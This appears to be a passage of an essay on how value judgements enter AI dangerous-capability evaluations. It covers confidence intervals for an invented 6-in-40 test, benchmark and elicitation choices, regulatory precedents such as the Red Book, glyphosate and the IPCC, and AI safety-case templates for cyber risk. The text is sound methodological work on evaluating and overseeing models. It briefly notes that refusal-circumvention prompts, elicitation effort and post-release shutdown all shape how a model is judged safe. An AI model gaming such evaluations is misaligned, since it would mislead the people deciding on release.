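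An evaluator who compares the estimate with the threshold will report "not reached", because 15 is less than 20. An evaluator who wants the whole interval to lie below 20 per cent will report "not ruled out", because 29 is more than 20. The stricter evaluator would have been satisfied only if the model had succeeded at most 3 times, since 3 successes give an upper bound of 19.9 per cent. Both evaluators have calculated correctly, but they disagree whenever the model succeeds between 4 and 7 times. Both would clear the model with fewer successes, and neither would with more.

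If we knew a model's true success rate, we could use the binomial formula to calculate the chance of each possible number of successes in 40 trials, and from that how often each rule would clear the model.

| True success rate | Chance of clearing the model if the estimate must be below 20 per cent | Chance of clearing it if the upper bound must be below 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 96 per cent | 42 per cent |
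| 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 3 per cent |

A model with a true rate of 20 per cent has reached the threshold, so clearing it is a mistake. An evaluator who relies on the estimate will clear such a model nearly half the time. One who relies on the upper bound will rarely do so, but more than half the time she will refuse to clear a model whose true rate is half the threshold. The 40 trials can't show which mistake is worse, so someone has to compare the harm from an under-protected model with the burden of needless safeguards, as in the error-cost rule.

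More testing would shrink the disagreement. If the model succeeded in 39 of 260 trials, the estimate would still be 15 per cent, but the upper bound would fall to 19.8 per cent and both evaluators would clear the model. That takes six and a half times as many trials, and somebody has to decide whether the added precision is worth the money and the delay.

The 20 per cent threshold is also a choice. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a business might set a cut-off for a chatbot's scores, such as a score for how faithfully it sticks to its source documents. The business first finds out how much risk its stakeholders will tolerate, then turns that tolerance into acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and only then looks for a cut-off in the data. The paper is about commercial software, but a threshold for a dangerous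 ability also has to start from somebody's tolerance for risk.

They suggest that if stakeholders accept made-up answers only 5 per cent of the time, the required confidence level is 95 per cent. That does not follow, because how often a failure may happen is a different question from how sure we must be about its frequency. In the invented example, the policy specifies a 20 per cent success rate but no confidence level, so the evaluators have to choose one.

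The policy also doesn't mention repeated attempts, though a misuser who fails can try again. If each try has an independent 15 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval instead of 15 per cent gives roughly 30 and 82 per cent. If the policy had set its limit at a 20 per cent chance of success within five tries, this model would exceed it at every rate in the interval.

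With 40 trials, an evaluator who insisted on the upper bound could not have cleared any model. Even if the model never succeeded, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 9 per cent per try, or 37 per cent over five tries. She could have worked this out before the first trial. The five-try figure assumes that the misuser can recognise a success, which is easy if the task is breaking into a server and much harder if it is writing a laboratory protocol.

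### Choices outside the arithmetic

Before the evaluators ran any trials, someone chose which harm to test for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested for familiar risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as stock prompts for getting round a model's refusals. Only two looked for unforeseen behaviour, probably largely because familiar risks are easier to measure.

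Evaluators cannot avoid ranking harms, because no test covers every harm. They can state what they left out, as they did for 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or they can take their list of harms from someone else. A benchmark called AIR 2024 bases its categories on 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. This makes governments and companies responsible for the ranking, but the benchmark leaves out any risk that neither has written down.

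The evaluator next chooses a proxy for the harm. CSET distinguishes between a model that lowers the barrier to misuse, by making a harmful task quicker or easier, and one that raises the ceiling, by letting someone achieve a more dangerous result. An evaluator will test for the first if they mostly fear large numbers of amateurs, and for the second if they mostly fear a few experts. A policy can settle which of these matters more.

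How well a test score tracks the harm is a factual question, but often nobody can answer it. Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies for proxies, because researchers turn an abstract harm into test prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, that does not necessarily mean its users suffer half as much harm. MEDFAIR, a benchmark for fairness in medical AI, linked its scores to established clinical measures. Evaluators of catastrophic risks have no record of catastrophes to compare their scores with, so they have to explain what they think the task stands for and why.

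The result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists some things testers control, including the wording of prompts, the tools the model can use, and the inference budget, which limits how much text the model may produce or how many queries it may answer. Suppose the evaluators in the example got their 6 successes after two days of improving the prompts, and would have got 14 after two weeks. The model would be below the threshold or well above it depending on when they stopped.

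There is always another prompt to try, so evaluators can't eliminate this judgement. The developer's policy can at least require a minimum effort, which stops a team from giving up early because it likes the result. Evaluators can also report the success rate at several levels of effort. If the rate was still rising when they stopped, readers will know to distrust the last figure.

Testers also have to imagine who might misuse the AI. That person might be a student with a free account and an afternoon, or the leader of a well-funded group with two biologists and no deadline. In studies with human participants, volunteers recruited by the evaluators stand in for the misuser. CSET notes that even the volunteers' moods and how well they work together can affect the outcome. In the RAND study of attack planning, the creativity of the scenarios also made a difference, which rigid scoring methods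 did not capture.

Which misusers exist and what they want are factual questions that a security agency can probably answer better than an AI company can. How much protection the public should have against a rare but skilled attacker is a value judgement that the agency can't derive from those facts. Whoever writes the policy should make that judgement, and the evaluators should report the attacker's skill level and number of attempts they assumed.

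Evaluators then have to combine the results. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for doing so. A combined figure can also hide where a model succeeds. Suppose the hazardous task has four stages, the evaluators ran ten trials of each, and all 6 successes came in the third stage. The overall rate is still 15 per cent, but the third-stage rate is 60 per cent. The model is little use to someone who needs help with every stage, but it could provide the help that someone stuck at the third stage needs.

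This is the easiest value judgement to remove. The evaluators can publish four results instead of one and leave the weighting to the reader. If the policy requires a single number, it should also specify the weights.

Finally, values can affect how the summary is worded. If a model succeeds in 6 of 40 trials, "the model can perform the task" and "the model failed in most trials" are both true, but they leave readers with very different impressions. Yu and colleagues recommend "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead of "probability", because a failure rate on selected prompts is not the chance of harm in real use. Giving the raw count removes most of the slant. An author still has to decide what comes first, but a developer and an evaluator could agree on standard wording before they know the result.

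### Mixed claims

Some findings depend on values even when nobody disputes the statistics. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis mixed if it is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement.

One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with life, or as good functioning, and choosing one of these means taking a view on what makes a life go well. This problem is separate from inductive risk, because the claim would still depend on such a view even if scientists agreed on a standard of proof and never considered the consequences of errors again.

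In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Leonard Dung applies this idea to AI alignment research, by which he means experiments on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He accepts that values influence every science, but argues that they influence alignment research unusually strongly. The field is young and its methods are unsettled, so mistakes are likely. They also matter a great deal, because companies use the results when deciding which systems to deploy, and regulators may come to use them too. The field's central claims also mix fact with value judgement, because calling a system aligned partly means saying that its behaviour is desirable.

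Dung's main example is a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. Bai and colleagues reported that they could combine it with training for specialised skills "without any degradation in alignment or performance". Whether that is true depends on what counts as helpful, harmless and honest. Someone might think the raters undervalued long, nuanced answers because these take effort to read. By that standard, the training might have worked less well than the paper claims, so this person could dispute the finding while agreeing with the researchers on every rating in the data.

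Dung's argument applies to some safety tests better than others. Dangerous-capability tests involve uncertainty and serious consequences, but "the model gained administrator access to the test server in 6 of 40 trials" is not a mixed claim, since people with opposite politics could check the server log and agree. "The model gives meaningful help to attackers" and "the model is safe to release" are mixed claims. His point about mixed claims matters most for tests of alignment or harmful content, and for the summaries of all tests. In the invented example, the evaluators could delete the word "hazardous" without changing the result, though the hazard is the reason for running the test.

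The usual reply is that researchers can make a mixed claim conditional on a definition, much as Betz proposed for doubtful findings in general. *Values in science* (Peters 2020) gives the example of the claim that happiness does not always promote well-being. A scientist can say instead that if well-being means satisfaction with life, happiness does not always promote it. People can test this conditional claim whatever they think about the good life. Similarly, Bai and colleagues could have said that their model stayed harmless if "harmless" means whatever their hired raters judged harmless.

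Alexandrova objects, as Peters recounts it, that someone still has to choose the definition, so the judgement has only moved. She also thinks it would be wasteful to leave the choice to philosophers or elected bodies, since scientists learn about values through their work. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions did to orphans. Peters replies that philosophers and politicians who did their job properly would ask the psychologists. He seems to be right, and an evaluator who has watched a model fail in many ways can likewise tell the people writing a policy what ought to count as success. But a conditional finding protects only readers who see the condition, and a manager who hears that the model "stayed harmless" accepts the raters' definition of harmless without knowing it.

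Dung accepts that conditional findings may be possible in principle, but he observes that alignment researchers rarely present their results that way. In the abstracts of the empirical studies in his overview of the field, he found no assumption described as ethical and no conclusion presented as depending on an ethical assumption. The same was usually true of the main texts. Bai and colleagues explained that they left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to the raters, and they acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would be useful, but they did not present their main results as conditional on the raters' judgement.

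This evidence is modest. Dung examined a few well-known papers, and he says that only a comprehensive review could show how common the habit is. His standard is also demanding, because a paper that defines harmlessness by raters' scores still fails unless it calls the definition an ethical assumption, ties its results to that assumption, and mentions reasonable alternatives. Yu and colleagues asked a different question in their larger review, but their findings give him some support. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard.

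Dung describes his paper as a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed. It appears not to have come out in a journal since, and nobody seems to have published a reply.

He does not think researchers could make every assumption explicit, because a paper that tried would be overloaded with conditions, and researchers would still need values to decide which alternatives to mention. He wants them to state the most important and controversial assumptions, and to let citizens' panels and experts from other fields examine them. He would not let the public's view settle everything. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) also warns that systematically aligning scientists' value judgements with democratically endorsed ones would have serious drawbacks.

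Alexandrova recommends checking whether a result holds despite disagreement about the values behind it, which doesn't require a panel. If the model in the example had succeeded 20 times in 40, the Wilson interval would run from 35 to 65 per cent, and the evaluators could report that the model was over the threshold whichever rule they preferred and however many tries they allowed the misuser, which they can't do with the 6 successes in the example.

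### Two summaries of the same test

The evaluators in the example could end their report with a verdict:

> We tested whether the model can complete the hazardous task. Its success rate was 15 per cent, below the capability threshold of 20 per cent.

Or they could give the data and the conditions (the details of the set-up are also invented):

> With its safeguards off, the model completed the task in 6 of 40 independent trials (15 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 7 to 29 per cent). We spent two days improving the prompts and gave the model a web browser and two hours per trial. The estimate is below the developer's threshold of a 20 per cent success rate per attempt, but these data do not rule out a rate above it. The upper bound would have been below 20 per cent only if the model had succeeded in 3 or fewer trials. If the true rate is 15 per cent, a user who makes five independent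 attempts has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. We did not test whether the model helps experts or whether it poses other harms.

A manager who receives the verdict can act on it immediately without knowing any statistics. If the company's policy required evaluators to use the estimate, the verdict also protects her from colleagues who want to change the rule now that they have seen the score. But she can't tell how uncertain the 15 per cent is, because the verdict omits the number of trials and the interval. She also doesn't know that another reasonable rule would have given the opposite answer, or that this rule would clear a model exactly at the threshold 44 per cent of the time. She therefore has no reason to ask for a stricter standard, even if she would have wanted one.

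The longer summary lets her apply her own standard. She can pay for another 220 trials, or notice that the five-attempt figure matters a great deal if the company plans to offer free, unlimited access. But the summary takes more time and skill to read, and she has to defend the decision herself because she can no longer say that the evaluators cleared the model. It also makes it easier for her to fool herself. If she has a launch date to meet and didn't commit to a rule before the trials began, she can quote "the estimate is below the threshold" and ignore the rest.

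## What happened when other regulators separated assessment from decision

US agencies that regulate toxic chemicals faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Manufacturers found their rules onerous, others thought the agencies were callously slow, and both groups blamed the way officials assessed risks. An industry body, the American Industrial Health Council, and a bill in the House of Representatives proposed giving risk assessment to an organisation outside the agencies. Congress asked for a study of such ideas, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

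The report divided risk assessment into four steps. In hazard identification, analysts ask whether a chemical can cause a disease. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the chance of disease grows with the dose. In exposure assessment, they estimate how much of the chemical people take in. In risk characterisation, they combine these results into an estimate of the harm and describe how uncertain that estimate is.

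In the chapter *Recommendations*, the committee asked agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and considering what to do about it. It included both "scientific findings and policy judgments" in assessment, and left the political, economic and technical considerations that shape regulation to the second step, so the distinction was not one between facts and values.

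The committee had concluded that nobody could assess risks without some policy judgements. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the Red Book, lists 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where an analyst may have to choose between scientifically plausible options. One is whether to count benign tumours, which is much like the pathologist's choice about doubtful cells. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and said a scientist's reasons for them could mix fact, experience and personal values in ways that are hard to separate.

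### One default assumption and its effect

Laboratories give rats and mice high doses of a chemical because a low dose would cause too few tumours to detect. The largest study as of 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 per cent. Regulators often cared about smaller risks, between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Analysts estimate these risks by fitting a curve to the results at high doses and extending it to lower doses.

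The Red Book gives an example from a study of diethylnitrosamine, a chemical that causes cancer in rats. Analysts used three models to estimate the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. In the one-hit model, a single event in a cell can start a cancer. In the multihit model, it takes several, so risk falls faster as the dose shrinks. In the multistage model, a cell goes through a series of changes.

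The one-hit model gives the risk at dose d as 1 − e^(−λd), which is very close to λd when the dose is small. If a dose of 0.03 parts per billion (ppb) causes one cancer in a million, then 2.7 ppb, which is 90 times as much, causes about 90 in a million. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the multistage model, on the assumption that its risk is also proportional to dose at these levels.

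| Model | Dose causing one cancer per million rats | Estimated cancers per million rats at 2.7 ppb |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 0.03 ppb | about 90 |
| Multistage | 0.04 ppb | about 68 |
| Multihit | 2.7 ppb | 1 |

(The committee's own comment on the doses appears to get the direction wrong, since it describes the one-hit and multistage models as giving lower risks per unit of dose.)

If a regulator wants to limit the risk to one in a million and the animals' feed contains 0.3 ppb, the feed is ten times over the limit under the one-hit model but well within it under the multihit model. The analyst must then convert rat doses into human doses, and the committee found that the choice of conversion method could change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35. If that full range applied here, two competent analysts who agreed on all the observations could still differ by a factor of about 3,000.

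More experiments of the same kind would not settle the matter. The committee showed five curves that fitted one set of mouse data about equally well but diverged below the tested doses. Most experts rejected one curve because they could not think of a biological mechanism that would produce it, but they could neither confirm nor exclude a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm. A finer-scale plot of data from the 24,000-animal study showed bladder tumours increasing even at the lowest doses, although the data had at first seemed to show a threshold.

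The committee proposed that agencies choose between such options in advance and write the choices down as guidelines for all chemicals. Regulators now call these choices defaults. An agency that always uses the one-hit model makes a value judgement in favour of caution, which the committee could accept. But if the agency used that model for chemicals it wanted to ban and the multihit model for chemicals it wanted to keep, its decisions would determine its evidence, and the committee thought this would seriously undermine the assessment.

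Risk assessment remains political even when agencies use defaults. The Red Book chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, adopted a cancer policy in 1980 that reflected the outlook of its senior officials. When the committee was writing, new management was preparing changes that reflected its own outlook. But a default that applies to every chemical is harder to adjust in favor of one product, and people can debate it publicly before they know whom it will hurt.

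### Why the committee rejected separate institutions

The committee refused to recommend any organisational arrangement and opposed moving assessment outside the agencies. It found no clear evidence on whether analysts who worked further from policy makers were less influenced by them. Agencies differed in so many other respects that the committee called its predictions "unavoidably judgmental".

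Congress had already tried full separation for workplace hazards. In 1970 it created OSHA to set standards and placed a research institute, NIOSH, in a different government department to study the hazards and recommend standards. Congress hoped that scientists there would be freer to do research and less exposed to political influence. The two organisations were hard to coordinate, and relatively few of NIOSH's documents led to OSHA standards. A court also told OSHA to review the underlying studies itself. OSHA hired its own health scientists, and the government paid for some of the same work twice.

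The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a milder separation in 1976, when it set up a Carcinogen Assessment Group whose staff were insulated from the daily pressures of the offices that wrote regulations. The group assessed about 150 chemicals in six years, but EPA's Office of Toxic Substances did not use it, apparently in part because the group took too long. Some of the group's guidelines were also unwritten, so outside reviewers often did not know which defaults it had applied and could not tell its scientific findings from its policy choices.

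The best argument for some kind of separation comes from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) handling of nitrite, a food preservative. In 1979 the public learned that the FDA was considering action against nitrite even though its scientists had not yet evaluated the critical toxicity data or referred them to an independent panel. Critics often cited the case afterwards as an example of a decision preceding its assessment.

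The FDA handled a green colour additive better. An outside board reviewed the original data, re-examined the pathology slides and ran its own statistical analysis, and was asked only how strong the evidence of cancer was. It found the evidence inconclusive. FDA staff then estimated how large the risk might be if they called the additive safe and were wrong, and only after that concluded that the additive was unlikely to cause cancer in people. This order fits Rudner's argument, because the board could leave the consequences of an error to FDA staff, who had the explicit job of weighing them before the decision.

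The committee preferred procedures like these to new institutions. Besides a written assessment, it wanted a panel of outside scientists to review the evidence before the agency announced a course of action, since agencies become less receptive to criticism afterwards. The panel's opinion would be public but not binding. Panelists could not review a substance if they or their employer had a substantial economic interest in it or had taken a public position on it. The committee had seen that at OSHA, advisory committees made up of interest-group representatives usually ended up debating policy.

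### What the reports of 1996 and 2009 tried to repair

An agency could follow the Red Book faithfully and still not address the concerns of the people affected. Suppose analysts calculate the cancer risk from a waste incinerator, but the people who live beside it are worried about asthma and about eating fish from the river. A better estimate of the cancer risk won't satisfy them. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) blamed part of such conflict on a misconception of risk characterisation and its place in the wider process. It argued that characterising a risk involves complex, value-laden judgements, and that affected citizens often have essential information that the experts lack.

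They proposed an "analytic-deliberative process", in which scientists, officials and affected people discuss what to study, including how to formulate the problem and which outcomes to consider, as well as what to do about the results. They admitted that many of their examples had not been carefully evaluated and that the parts of the process had no clear definition of success. They also took concerns about its practicality seriously.

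Hicks and colleagues report that Douglas noticed *Understanding Risk* does not discuss how much evidence is enough. That is one of the main judgements that critics of the value-free ideal care about. MacGillivray objected that participation in practice tends to concern how to frame the question and seldom extends to the inferences. Hicks and colleagues reply that it can extend to them, and cite a case in which Douglas found that it had. Under the 1996 model, the residents near the incinerator could help choose between studying asthma and cancer, but they had no obvious say in whether to use the one-hit or the multihit curve.

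By 2009 the more pressing complaint was that assessments took too long and did not help the people who had asked for them. The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) describes a process that was "bogged down", with some major assessments taking more than ten years. EPA had been assessing trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010. The committee wanted analysts to use assessments to compare options for managing a risk, so managers, analysts and other interested people would agree on the options and the questions before the analysis began. Analysts would still have to describe accurately what the research did and did not show, and the committee kept the Red Book's four steps.

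It also criticised the form of some results. For many diseases other than cancer, EPA published a reference dose, an amount that people could take in every day without appreciable risk. This gave managers a line between safety and possible harm but no estimate of the harm on either side, so they couldn't work out what a partial reduction in exposure would achieve. The committee wanted EPA to redefine the figure so that managers could see what percentage of a population was likely to be above or below a stated level of risk, and with what confidence. Jeffrey had made much the same complaint about vaccine laboratories that report a verdict without a probability.

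The committee also found unwritten defaults. When researchers had not studied a chemical enough, analysts often left it out of the assessment, so it carried no weight in the decision. In effect, they assumed that an understudied chemical was safe. An AI developer makes the same assumption if it tests a model for three dangers and then discusses the model's risk as though there were no others. The committee asked EPA to replace these hidden defaults with explicit ones, and to calculate how much the estimate changed whenever the agency departed from a default.

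### The European Food Safety Authority and glyphosate

The European Union chose the institutional separation that the Red Book committee had rejected. The "mad cow disease" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official food advice, and a 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks. The European Commission and the member states make the decisions. They must take EFSA's findings into account, but may also consider other legitimate factors and take precautions when the science is uncertain.

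The weedkiller glyphosate severely tested this arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised the IARC panel, and more than 90 other scientists wrote to urge the Commission to disregard EFSA's finding.

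Critics of EFSA's glyphosate assessment pointed to mouse studies in which tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA had discounted these results, partly because differences between individual dose groups and controls were not statistically significant, and partly because the tumour rates fell within the range seen in untreated mice in other studies. EFSA replied that the increases were inconsistent across a large number of studies, and that some appeared only at very high doses. It added that it had assessed glyphosate alone, whereas IARC had also considered commercial mixtures.

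Both sides presented this as a dispute about science, and it mostly was. But it also involved questions such as what statistical significance to require and how to weigh positive studies against negative ones. In 1983 the Red Book committee had listed very similar questions among those that science often leaves open. Separating EFSA from the Commission left EFSA's experts to settle them, and governments received the answer.

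The separation did help with the decision. The Commission first proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for 15 years, but many governments resisted. In November 2017 the member states approved a five-year renewal by 18 votes to 9, with one abstention. EFSA did not have to change its conclusion to allow the shorter period. Governments that opposed glyphosate could vote against it and answer to their own voters.

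The terms EFSA uses can still bring its assessments close to the decision. EFSA calls a concern critical when it affects all the proposed uses of a substance and so prevents approval. An expert who applies the term is therefore also saying that the Commission may not approve the substance. In 2023 EFSA reported no "critical areas of concern" about glyphosate, although it listed gaps in the data. Governments again failed to agree, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

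### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, reviews research for governments and aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It says what different levels of warming would do and what it would take to avoid them, but doesn't tell any country how much to cut its emissions. Scientists write the chapters. Government delegates then approve a summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists make sure it stays consistent with the chapters. Unlike at EFSA, the people who will make the decisions help word the assessment.

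At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates considered a summary of a report on ways to limit emissions. The draft summary included graphs that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising quickly in upper-middle-income countries. Several developing countries objected because the UN climate treaty divides countries differently. They feared that rich countries would use the new groups in negotiations to shift obligations onto them. The delegates removed the graphs from the summary, but they stayed in the full report.

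Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also cut most of the summary's text on his subject. He thought they had a conflict of interest, because many of them also negotiated for their countries, but he did not accuse them of misconduct. He suggested the result was really a summary by policymakers.

The objecting governments were right that the choice of groups was not neutral. The graphs were accurate, but graphs of emissions per person or of emissions since 1850 would also have been accurate, and each would have helped a different side. Stavins was also right that removing accurate information is a poor remedy. The delegates could have asked for several groupings side by side, much as the pathologist in the earlier example could publish her doubtful slides separately. The IPCC's procedure produces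 a summary that governments cannot easily disown, but only if they are willing to approve it.

### When the assessor is also the seller

These cases moderately support keeping assessments separate from decisions. Written assessments and outside review made it easier to see which judgements officials had relied on, and the glyphosate votes show that politicians can depart from expert advice without rewriting it. The evidence for assigning assessment and decision to separate institutions is weaker. Few of NIOSH's documents led to OSHA standards, and although other EPA offices asked the Carcinogen Assessment Group for assessments, the Office of Toxic Substances did not. None of these cases was an experiment, so we can't tell how much the agencies' structures affected these outcomes.

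The comparison with AI is weakest on motive. The Red Book committee was willing to let agency staff assess risks in-house, but those agencies had a legal duty to protect health and sold nothing. An AI developer's evaluators work for the company that will profit from the release. The committee would have barred them from reviewing an assessment of their own employer's product, even if it had been willing to consider an assessment they wrote.

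Companies in older industries test their own products. A company that wants to market a food additive in the United States or a pesticide in Europe supplies most of the safety data. Nuclear operators even argue in a safety case that their own plants are safe. But a public authority then examines the evidence, and the company can't sell the product or run the plant without the authority's approval. The Red Book committee thought the power to withhold approval greatly affected the quality of assessments, because an agency whose approval is required can demand the data it needs, while other agencies often have to find the data themselves. Since 2021, companies seeking approval in the EU have also had to notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

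Without such an authority, separating the evaluation team from management may protect very little. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) warns that when companies in risky industries such as AI announce risk task forces and "ethics watchdogs", they may create a façade of concern for safety while the danger continues. The paper also draws on political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that calling something a "risk" instead of a "hazard" invites long analyses and leaves it in place until someone proves it unacceptable. The long wait for an assessment of trichloroethylene fits his description. An AI developer benefits from the same kind of delay if it can release its model before the evaluation is finished, but not if it has to wait for the result.

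The IPCC is a better precedent for the International AI Safety Report than for an evaluation of one model before its release, because both the IPCC and the report survey research for policymakers. The IPCC does not have to decide on a short deadline whether a product may go on sale.

The Red Book's advice on defaults is easier to apply to AI, because a company can follow it without a regulator. Before testing, the company can decide how many attempts to assume a misuser will make, which end of a confidence interval to use, and what to assume about dangers it has not tested. The committee's reason for fixing these choices in advance applies more strongly to a company, which knows how much money depends on its next model. But EPA's defaults applied to every manufacturer's chemicals, while an AI developer that sets its own defaults can change them when a model fails.

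## What a safety case has to assume about acceptable risk

An AI developer would find it harder to change its defaults after a bad result if it had to defend them in a safety case. An evaluation report can stop at "the model succeeded in 6 of 40 trials", but a developer writing a safety case must also argue from that result that the model is safe enough to use.

The method entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries took it up after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that a product was safe by following set design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe.

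Two papers from 2024 did much to bring the method to advanced AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues use the phrase "safe enough" instead. Someone still has to decide which harms are significant and what counts as unlikely under Clymer's wording, although it sounds more factual.

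### The parts of a safety case

On Buhl's account, a safety case has four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope stating the conditions under which the arguments hold. Readers should assume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision.

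The father at the frozen pond could write a safety case. His top claim might be that the pond is safe enough for his two children to skate on this afternoon if they stay within ten metres of the bank. The time, the number of children and the distance limit define the claim's scope. He could then divide the top claim into two sub-claims, that the ice will hold the children and that he can reach them if it breaks. Safety engineers call this step decomposition.

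His evidence is that the ice was 12 centimetres thick in each of five holes. He measured nowhere else, so he uses a claim about the holes in place of a claim about the whole pond, which engineers call substitution. This works only if the ice is just as thick between the holes, and a careful author states that assumption as a side-claim. A warm spring under the ice could make it false. Engineers call such a possible flaw a defeater, and they want the author to list defeaters openly.

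The father can measure the ice and time himself running across it, but he has to decide, rather than measure, whether the remaining chance of an accident is small enough.

Even the scope of a safety case requires a decision. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system whose safety they will argue for. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. If an AI developer draws the boundary around the model alone, for example, software that lets the model run commands on a customer's computers is part of the environment, and the developer's case doesn't have to show that this software is safe.

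### A template for cyber risk, claim by claim

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. They call this an inability argument because the developer claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The table gives the main claims, each of which depends on the ones below it.

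| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| The whole system | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk |
| One kind of risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Kinds of attack | It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks or through novel ones |
| One route to harm | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure |
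| Test tasks | It scores below the apprentice's level on a set of tasks about finding weaknesses and a set about exploiting them |
| Test results | It scored below that level in every test set-up, and the evaluators drew out its full ability |

The developer has to decide which harms count before it can write the upper rows. Goemans and colleagues mention weapons and loss of control as further risks that would need their own safety cases, and they say their list is incomplete. The developer must therefore also claim that it has identified every major kind of risk. It then has to decide which cyberattacks count. The template's example claim concerns attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, so it could still be true if a model helped the same non-expert empty pensioners' bank accounts.

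Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning applies to an attacker's skill but not to the scale of his attacks, because a model might let a criminal attack a thousand companies instead of one without making him more skilled. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and leave it to further research.

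The claim about the non-expert also depends on a comparison. To set the apprentice's level, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. If the non-experts already had a rival company's model, the comparison would measure marginal risk instead. The developer must also decide how much help is tolerable. Under the template, a model that makes a non-expert much more dangerous still passes if it leaves him just short of an apprentice's level.

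Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on who benefits from taking it. Goemans and colleagues agree, but they leave benefits out of the safety case because they assume that someone else has already weighed them and set the acceptable level of risk. They call setting that level "a normative exercise beyond the scope of this paper". Whoever sets it would have to compare a programmer's gain from working faster with the harm to a patient whose hospital has no power, and these are usually different people.

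The template gives no figure for how likely is too likely. Goemans and colleagues used the word "unacceptable" instead because they thought a number would look more rigorous than current tests can justify. *Safety cases for frontier AI* offers an illustrative limit, under which a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. This limit treats an event that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills a million. If a model's cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks each fell just below the limit, they could add up to nearly three in ten million. The cyber template therefore includes a separate claim that the total risk is also acceptable.

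Finally, the developer must decide how much doubt to tolerate. Nobody can test a model for novel attacks because nobody knows what they would look like, so the template relies on monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if something goes wrong. Goemans and colleagues list two reasons this might fail: the harm might happen faster than anyone could respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. If the public can download the model, the developer can't recall it at all. Readers will disagree about whether a promise to react can substitute for evidence.

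The template also treats each claim as true or false, although no developer would be equally sure of them all. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each claim. Suppose a case depends on eight claims, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.4 per cent sure of each claim.

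Doubt about a safety argument limits how low a risk the developer can honestly claim, even though the model may be harmless if the argument is wrong. Let q be the chance that the argument fails somewhere, and let r be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if it does. The overall yearly risk is at least q × r, however low the risk would be if the argument were sound. If q is 0.34, as in the example with eight claims, and r is one in 100,000, the risk is at least 3.4 in a million, which is 34 times the sample limit.

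### "As low as reasonably practicable"

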